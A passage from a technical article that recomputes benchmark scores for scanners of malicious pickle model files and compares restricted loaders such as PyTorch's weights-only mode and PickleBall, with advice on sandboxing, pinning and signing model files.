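For the malicious files, that gives 28 / (28 + 4 + 2) = 82.4%. For the harmless files, the 126 correct passes replace the correct alarms, which gives 252 / (252 + 2 + 4) = 97.7%. The average of the two is 90.0%, which is the published score. But the scores for PickleScan and ClamAV in the same table cover only the malicious files.

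| Detector | Published F1 | Recomputed, malicious files | Recomputed, average of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 90.0% | 82.4% | 90.0% |
| Boosted trees | 83.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% |
| Local outlier factor | 66.7% | 66.7% | 80.5% |
| PickleScan | 19.2% | 19.2% | 9.6% |
| ClamAV | 7.2% | 7.2% | 50.8% |

ClamAV caught only 3 of 79 malicious files, but averaging its scores for malicious and harmless files would raise its result from 7% to 51%. A scanner that never raised an alarm would get 47% the same way. When every score is computed for the malicious files, the random forest still comes first in this test, but its lead over Fickling, the best outside scanner, shrinks from 27 points to 20.

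(The same arithmetic exposes a likely misprint. The paper lists a recall of 89.5% for its isolation forest, which is impossible with 16 malicious files. The F1 beside it fits 14 of 16, or 87.5%.)

The second collection, from Kellas and colleagues, has a bigger problem. On its 82 malicious and 255 harmless files, the random forest's rates work out to about 76 correct alarms, 100 false alarms and 6 misses. That gives an F1 of 59%, but the published score is 81.2%. Averaging the F1 scores for the two classes doesn't explain the difference, because it gives only 67%. The same rates would give 81% only if the collection had slightly more malicious files than harmless ones.

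This error changes the paper's conclusion. The abstract says that SafePickle beat PickleBall, a loader by Kellas and colleagues that blocks imports outside an allowlist, by 81.2% to 76.1%. But PickleBall's score, unlike SafePickle's, fits its published rates, so PickleBall did better. PickleScan scored higher than both, at 86.8%.

SafePickle's neural network also has a recomputed F1 of 59% on these files, but its balance of errors is very different, with about 35 misses and 31 false alarms.

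### 2. Find the files the scanner never judged

PickleScan's reported recall in that second collection, which has 82 malicious files, is 97.18%. No whole number out of 82 gives this figure, but 69 out of 71 does. The other 11 malicious files are missing from the calculation, probably because PickleScan couldn't read them. Counting them as misses lowers its F1 from 86.8% to about 81%.

Fickling's figures in the first collection are based on even fewer files. Its recall, false-positive rate and F1 of 62.7% are consistent with each other only if it classified 77 or 154 of the 727 files. Fickling, the strongest competitor in SafePickle's main comparison, therefore seems to have classified at most about a fifth of the files.

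What a missing verdict costs depends on what the user does next. ModelScan gave no verdict on 9 malicious and 209 harmless files in PickleBench, the benchmark by Qin and colleagues. The published F1 leaves these files out, and the other two rows are recomputed:

| Files without a verdict | Malicious files let through | Harmless files stopped | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left out, as published | 7 of 83 | 37 of 750 | 78% |
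| The user opens them | 16 of 92 | 37 of 959 | 74% |
| The user refuses them | 7 of 92 | 246 of 959 | 40% |

A cautious user should refuse them. For that user, ModelScan stops 26% of harmless files, not the published 4.9%.

Some papers may count a scanner's failure to process a file as a wrong verdict, whether the file is harmless or malicious. Ali and Case report that Fickling flagged all 252 harmless files in the Kellas collection but only 2 of the 84 malicious ones, for an F1 of 1.2%. They also say it couldn't parse PyTorch's archives and crashed on some opcodes. Counting a crash as a false alarm on a harmless file and a miss on a malicious one could explain this odd result. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), an older version of Fickling caught all 80 malicious files in nearly the same collection and flagged 96 of 254 harmless ones, which works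 out to an F1 of 62.5%.

Scanners that run the model have coverage problems too. The same paper introduces RE-MOAT, which loads each model and reports any action that a normal load wouldn't need. RE-MOAT raised no false alarms on files from Hugging Face, but this result leaves out 10,815 of the 88,789 files because they needed software that wasn't installed.

### 3. Work out how much could be luck

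DITTO missed none of the 92 malicious files in PickleBench. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in 92 files is (1 − m)^92. With a miss rate of 1%, that chance is 40%, so a perfect result wouldn't be surprising. With a miss rate of 3.2%, it falls to 5%. Statisticians usually use 5% as the cutoff, which gives the limit of about 3% mentioned earlier.

A useful shortcut when a test finds no errors is to divide 3 by the number of files. For 92 files, this gives 3.3%.

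In a small test, a single file can also change F1 noticeably. If SafePickle's random forest had caught one more of the 16 malicious files in its test, its F1 would have risen from 82% to 86%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 79%.

False-positive rates are just as uncertain, and the uncertainty matters more because these rates apply to so many files. DITTO averaged 7 false alarms on 959 harmless files, or 0.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.5%. Qin and colleagues ran the test three times, but they used the same files each time, so the repeats don't narrow this range much. The version of DITTO that used Gemini raised no false alarms, but its true rate could still be 0.3%.

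RE-MOAT's result on Hugging Face files is much stronger evidence. It raised no false alarms on almost 78,000 files, so its false-positive rate on files of that kind is probably below 0.004%.

All these ranges assume that the test files are a random sample of the files the scanner will later check. The benchmark files aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### 4. Look at the files and their labels

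PickleScan passed none of the 648 harmless files in SafePickle's first collection and 92.6% of the 255 in the second. Ohayon and colleagues used the same version and counted alarms the same way both times, so the difference must come from the files. The first result would make sense if most of the harmless files came from models that scanners had already flagged, but Ohayon and colleagues don't say how they chose them. PickleScan's F1 was 19% on one collection and 87% on the other, and we can't predict from either figure how it would do on a third.

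The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as an alarm. Ali and Case, using nearly the same files as the second collection, found that PickleScan flagged 16 of 252 harmless files, close to the 19 of 255 that Ohayon and colleagues found. PickleBench also contains these files, but its published figures imply that Qin and colleagues counted about 95 of them as false alarms. They probably included PickleScan's warnings about unknown imports, while the other two teams counted only imports that it labels dangerous.

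That would also explain why PickleScan missed 5 of 84 malicious files in Ali and Case's study, but none of the malicious files it could read in Qin and colleagues' study. In effect, PickleScan has two thresholds. The stricter one catches about 94% of malicious files and flags 6% of harmless ones in this collection, while the looser one catches nearly all malicious files and flags about 38% of harmless ones.

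Labels can change a score even when the scanner's output stays the same. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* scores the same scans twice. The second time, it moves 21 files from the malicious group to the harmless one, mostly because they only print a message. ModelScan flagged the same 89 files in both cases:

| | Original labels | After moving 21 files |
| --- | --- | --- |
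| Malicious and harmless files | 80 and 254 | 59 and 275 |
| ModelScan's false-positive rate | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| ModelScan's F1, recomputed | 86% | 73% |
| RE-MOAT's F1, recomputed | 85% | 100% |

ModelScan does slightly better with the original labels, and RE-MOAT does far better with the new ones. Both labellings are defensible because a hub removing harmful models and a person deciding whether to open a file have different needs.

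The one file without a payload in the Kellas collection was wrongly labeled malicious. Scanners that correctly passed it had been marked as missing a malicious file, while PickleBall was credited with detecting one. Ali and Case explain that PickleBall blocked the file only because it had no policy for the library involved. One file in 84 changes recall by just over a percentage point.

### 5. Multiply by the number of files

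Suppose a hub scans a million files and 100 of them are malicious. The real share is uncertain, but 100 is probably low. The search by Zhao and colleagues found about 130 malicious models per million, and RE-MOAT's 23 detections equal about 295 per million. Ali and Case found 41 among 105,000 models on Hugging Face in spring 2026 (about 390 per million), then another 105 among 224,164 by August (about 470 per million). These searches covered different formats and periods, so the numbers don't show a trend.

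Applying the PickleBench rates to the million files gives these recomputed figures:

| Scanner | False-positive rate | False alarms | Right alarms, if 100 files are malicious | Right alarms, if 400 are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DITTO | 0.7% | about 7,000 | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| ModelScan | 4.9% | about 49,000 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | about 287,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

The last two columns give precision. DITTO's F1 falls from 97% in the benchmark to about 3% at this scale, although the scanner hasn't changed. Given the uncertainty from step 3, it could raise between 3,000 and 15,000 false alarms.

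If 100 of the files are malicious, a scanner would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be right. By the shortcut above, showing that a scanner achieves this rate would mean testing it on at least 30,000 harmless files without a false alarm, and PickleBench has 959.

Ali and Case provide a check on this calculation. They ran four static scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face, and together the scanners flagged 565, of which only 8 (1.4%) were malicious. The combined false-positive rate was 5.6%, which is surprisingly low because one of the four scanners, Fickling, had flagged every harmless file in their benchmark. Benchmark rates don't carry over unchanged to real uploads, so a hub should measure the rates on a random sample of its own.

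### What a hub can do with the alarms

If a hub blocked every file that DITTO flagged, it would remove about 7,000 harmless models to stop 100 malicious ones. It could have people check each alarm first, but that would be slow. While building RE-MOAT, its developers needed between 10 minutes and 3 hours to decide whether one unfamiliar action by a model was legitimate, which is only a rough guide to how long checking an alarm would take. Even at 10 minutes each, DITTO's false alarms would take about 1,200 hours to check. PickleScan's would take 48,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person.

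Many false alarms have the same cause. In the test by Ali and Case, all of ModelScan's and PickleScan's false alarms came from `getattr`. A hub could work out once how a popular library uses that function and clear every file that uses it in exactly the same way, but it shouldn't clear files by the function's name alone.

A hub could also send flagged files to a second scanner that runs them in isolation, such as ModelShield. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,900 models a day, so it would need more than 200 days for a million files but only about a day and a half for the 7,100 that DITTO flags. The hub could then remove the models in which ModelShield detects harmful behavior, but it should keep the warning on the rest because ModelShield misses payloads that do nothing on the test computer.

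### Is a warning cheap?

A false alarm does less harm when a hub warns about a model than when it blocks the model, because users can still load it after reading the warning. This is a good reason to warn instead of block, as Hugging Face generally does, but a weaker reason to tolerate a high false-positive rate.

One reason is that a warning leaves users to check the file themselves. Kellas and colleagues describe a harmless language model with over a million downloads that Hugging Face's scanner marked as suspicious. They confirmed it was safe by reviewing the file's operations and then the source code of the library that made it. Few users could do this. If one download in 100 led someone to spend ten minutes trying, users would spend about 1,700 hours on a single model, when the hub could have checked it once.

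The other reason is that people learn to ignore warnings that are nearly always wrong. A scanner's recall divided by its false-positive rate is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds that a file is malicious. With the PickleBench figures, this factor is about 3.5 for PickleScan, 19 for ModelScan and 140 for DITTO.

If one file in 10,000 is malicious, a file that PickleScan flags has about a 1 in 2,900 chance of being malicious, and most people would reasonably load it anyway. A file that DITTO flags has about a 1 in 70 chance. For a file from an unknown account, a user might assume a 1% risk before scanning. A PickleScan warning would then raise it to about 3%, and a DITTO alarm to almost 60%. Even 3% is too much for a computer that stores passwords, especially if the same weights are available in a safer format.

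## Loading a model without relying on the scan

A user who has to load a model can limit what the file can do, which helps even if the scan was wrong. The best option is a file that can't run code. If the publisher offers only a pickle, the user can convert it in an isolated environment or open it with a restricted loader. If neither works, the user can run the model on a machine with no sensitive data and no network connection. PyTorch's *Security Policy* recommends similar precautions because "Pytorch models are programs".

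### Getting the weights without the pickle

Many popular repositories offer a safetensors file alongside the pickle, so the user should check for it first and make sure the loading program loads that file. It is safer still not to download the pickle at all. Kellas and colleagues found models adapted from Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings, which users rarely need just to run the model.

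Digregorio and colleagues point out that users of a weights-only file still have to trust the code for the architecture, which comes separately. Safetensors helps much less if that code is a Python file written by the same stranger who shared the weights.

If there is only a pickle, someone has to load it once to get the weights out. That is the dangerous step, so it belongs in a disposable container or virtual machine:

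1. Copy the pickle into the isolated environment, then cut off its network access.
2. Load the file there, with a restricted loader if possible.
3. Save the tensors as safetensors.
4. Copy out only the new file and delete the environment.

A machine that converts strangers' models should be isolated and shouldn't hold credentials that work anywhere else. In 2024, The Hacker News reported on HiddenLayer research which found that a malicious model submitted to Hugging Face's own conversion service could hijack it. The attacker could then pose as the conversion bot and request changes to any repository on the hub.

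The converted file can't run code when it loads, even if the pickle ran malicious code during conversion. But that code could have changed the weights, so the user should test the new model on a few inputs with known answers. Conversion also drops everything except the tensors, and some models won't work without a library that supplies the rest.

### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch's weights-only mode checks each name a pickle imports against an allowlist and stops with an error if a name is not on the list. When PyTorch introduced the mode in late 2022, it allowed basic Python types such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, along with PyTorch's types for tensors and their storage (PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*). Users originally had to turn the mode on, but it has been the default since version 2.6, although a program can still turn it off.

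A user can also extend the list. PyTorch has a function that reads a file without loading it and reports the imports the list doesn't cover, and the user can then add the ones they trust. The report can be incomplete, because some types are created only while the pickle runs.

Researchers have published two serious flaws in the mode itself:

| Flaw | What a malicious file could do | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- |
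| CVE-2025-32434 | Run commands | 2.6.0 |
| CVE-2026-24747 | Corrupt memory and potentially run code | 2.10.0 |

The first row comes from OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* and the second from NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) rates the newer flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. Anyone who relies on weights-only loading needs at least PyTorch 2.10.0. The installed version is worth checking, because Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the packages in two Debian releases, PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, as vulnerable.

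PyTorch also warns that the mode doesn't stop a file from crashing or overloading the computer, and that memory corruption may still be possible. Its security policy calls the mode "secure to our knowledge", but says it has a much larger attack surface than safetensors.

The mode also blocks many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues could examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file imported something outside the default list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, and many of the blocked imports came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. The main weights may still have loaded in some of these repositories, because one failing file was enough for a repository to be counted.

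Other frameworks have restricted loaders too. Three of the six flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found were in Keras's safe mode, and the other three were in Skops, a library that saves and loads scikit-learn models. Skops 0.12.0 fixed the two flaws in its model loader. Keras used to silently ignore safe mode for older HDF5 files, and Google's security team at first declined to fix this, replying, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." Keras's developers then extended safe mode to those files in version 3.11.3.

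### How PickleBall builds a list for each library

PyTorch has one default list for every model. PickleBall, the loader by Kellas and colleagues, derives a separate list for each library from its source code. The program that trained a model is usually unavailable, but the library that loads the model has to define what such a model contains. PickleBall works in five steps:

1. The user names the library and the class of model to expect.
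2. PickleBall puts that class in a queue and reads its definition.
3. If the class has its own method for rebuilding objects, PickleBall permits the function that this method names, and adds the types of the function's inputs to the queue.
4. If it has no such method, PickleBall permits the class itself, and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
5. When the queue is empty, the policy is complete. PickleBall then takes the place of Python's pickle loader and enforces the policy each time a model loads.

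The toy library from the first section shows how this works. Its `Model` class has one attribute, a `Tensor`, and a function named `read_weights_to_tensor` rebuilds each tensor from a file:

| Class in the queue | What the source code shows | What the policy permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `Model` | No rebuilding method, one attribute of type `Tensor` | Importing `Model` |
| `Tensor` | A rebuilding method that names `read_weights_to_tensor` | Importing and calling `read_weights_to_tensor` |

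The function's only input is a file name, which is plain text and needs no import, so the analysis ends there. This policy does not allow a pickle to start another program.

PickleBall keeps separate lists for imports and calls. For the 16 real libraries tested, its policies permitted 767 to 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls. Most of the permitted names are classes that a file may use to create an object, but attackers usually need to call an arbitrary function.

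Reading source code can't reveal every attribute an object will have, because Python lets a program attach new ones at any time. So when PickleBall meets an unlisted import, it keeps loading the model, puts an inert stand-in where the object would go, and raises an error only if code tries to use the stand-in. Twelve models for flair, a text-analysis library, contained leftover training records that the policy didn't cover, but they loaded because nothing used those records.

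Building a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it slowed loading by less than 3% on average. But PickleBall is still research software. The team had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis worked. They also used PyTorch's weights-only list for parts of PyTorch that the analysis couldn't handle.

### Restricted loaders and scanners on the same files

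Kellas and colleagues compared both loaders with ModelScan and with ModelTracer, a dynamic scanner that loads each model and watches what it does:

| Tool | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files refused or flagged (of 252) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 |
| Weights-only loading | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

Neither loader let a malicious file run its payload. ModelScan raised far fewer false alarms, but a user who trusted it would have opened nine malicious files.

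The totals hide large differences between libraries:

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by weights-only | Loaded by PickleBall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 | 149 | 149 | 149 |

Weights-only loading failed on every model from four libraries and on none from the other twelve. It comes with PyTorch and needs no setup, so it makes sense to try it first and use PickleBall only for libraries whose models weights-only loading can't load. PickleBall did slightly worse than weights-only loading on MeloTTS, where two models loaded a second pickle during use, which PickleBall's policy didn't cover.

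YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 refusals. Kellas and colleagues blame inconsistent naming, since the files sometimes use a shorter name for a component than the library does. Qin and colleagues point to imports such as `getattr`, which these models need and an attacker could misuse. A list of alternative names would be an easy remedy for the first problem, but permitting `getattr` to remedy the second would weaken the protection. Neither paper tests which cause matters more.

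### Three objections to restricted loaders

All the malicious files in the comparison called functions that loading a model doesn't require. An attacker who knows the allowlist could try to do harm using only permitted functions, by combining them or giving them unusual inputs. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that PickleBall doesn't prevent this, though in 2025 they knew of no such attack.

How much this matters depends on how functions are chosen for the list. Trail of Bits reviewed the imports on Fickling's machine-learning allowlist by hand, and argues that a file can't carry an exploit if every import meets its four conditions. PickleBall has no comparable check and permits a function because the library needs it, whether or not the function is harmless. Limiting calls to about 60 functions gives an attacker few options, but nobody has shown that an attack using only those functions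 is impossible.

Another objection is that restricted loaders depend on the code already on the computer being safe. PickleBall is designed on the assumption that the library isn't malicious, so a malicious library would get a policy that permits its own malicious functions. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports malicious files that passed weights-only loading on machines where a permitted library had been altered. However, anyone who uses a model has to run its library anyway, and an attacker who controls the library hardly needs the model file. That is a fair answer for a well-known library from its official source, but it doesn't help someone who follows a model page's instructions to install an unfamiliar package.

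The practical objection is that people learn to switch the protection off when it refuses to load their files. Kellas and colleagues found that flair's maintainers had switched it off for all their users, because flair's models don't load in weights-only mode. PyTorch's error message lists unrestricted loading as the first of two ways to proceed, with a warning to use it only for trusted sources. PyTorch's documentation recommends it for old files that contain a whole model. The security policy says never to load an untrusted file this way, but a user who has just seen an error may not look for the policy.

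The best argument for PickleBall is that it refuses fewer harmless files, which gives people less reason to turn it off. Users can also set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` to force weights-only mode even where a library has disabled it. Some models will then fail to load, but the user will find out that the library would have loaded them without protection.

### Running the model in isolation

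When no restricted loader accepts the file, the remaining option is to run it where it can do little damage. The PyTorch policy recommends a container or a virtual machine. A virtual machine is the stronger barrier, because a container shares the core of the operating system with the computer it runs on.

Much of the protection comes from keeping network access and private data out of the environment where the model is loaded. The malicious models found on hubs mostly stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control, and both are useless to the attacker without a network connection. The user should therefore download everything the model requires, disconnect the environment, and only then load the file. The environment should contain no passwords, access keys or personal folders. The policy also advises against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model, even inside a sandbox.

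Isolation limits the harm a file can do, but it doesn't show whether the file is harmless. A payload that does nothing in a virtual machine may still work elsewhere, so a week without suspicious activity in the virtual machine is a poor reason to move the model to an ordinary computer.

### Pinning and signing

Pinning stops a program from loading a file that has changed since the user checked it. The user records the file's hash, or the identifier of an exact version of the repository, and the program rejects anything else. Pinning the whole repository is better than pinning only the weights, because Python files and chat templates can change separately. Pinning the Mir2k models would have kept the earlier, harmless templates, but also the trojan that was in the files from the start.

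A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded. Comparing the file's hash with one published elsewhere can also reveal tampering on the way to the user. If the published hash is on the same page as the file, an attacker who takes over the account can change both.

A digital signature ties the file to a publisher. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who takes over the publisher's hub account without getting the private key can't sign a replacement file with it. Signed provenance also states where the file came from, such as the code and training run that produced it. But a valid signature doesn't show that the signer is honest, and the people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed their malware with their own key. Users therefore also need a reliable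 way to learn which key belongs to the real publisher.

### A popular model with a warning

The harmless model from the previous section, with over a million downloads and a warning label, is flair/ner-english-fast. It finds names in English text and is stored as a pickle file. Suppose someone who doesn't know that Kellas and colleagues found it harmless wants to use it on a work laptop that holds many passwords.

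The user first checks that the repository is genuine by following a link from flair's documentation, since the name and download count are weak evidence. If the documentation links to the repository, the model probably comes from the same people as the library, whose code the user is about to run anyway. This makes an attack less likely, though someone could still have taken over the account. The user then records the exact version of the repository.

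Next, the user looks for a safetensors version that flair can open. If there is one, the user can load it instead of the pickle, and the warning about the pickle no longer matters.

The warning may be a false alarm, like those on popular YOLO models, but most users would struggle to confirm this by checking the model's imports. The flair models in the comparison used 34 different imports, and few users could say what each one is for.

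The user then tries weights-only loading. Flair's loading function switches it off, so the user has to force it on. The model then fails to load, as all 18 flair models did in the comparison. To permit the missing imports one by one, the user would need the same knowledge as for judging the warning. PickleBall can load this model, so a user who can generate a policy for the installed version of flair could run it on the laptop.

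Most people won't be able to do that. If their text isn't confidential, they should put the model and its library in a virtual machine, disconnect it from the network, and process the text there. If the text is confidential, or a virtual machine is too much trouble, they should choose another name-finding model that comes in safetensors format. They shouldn't call flair's normal loading function on the laptop, even though this particular file would have been harmless.
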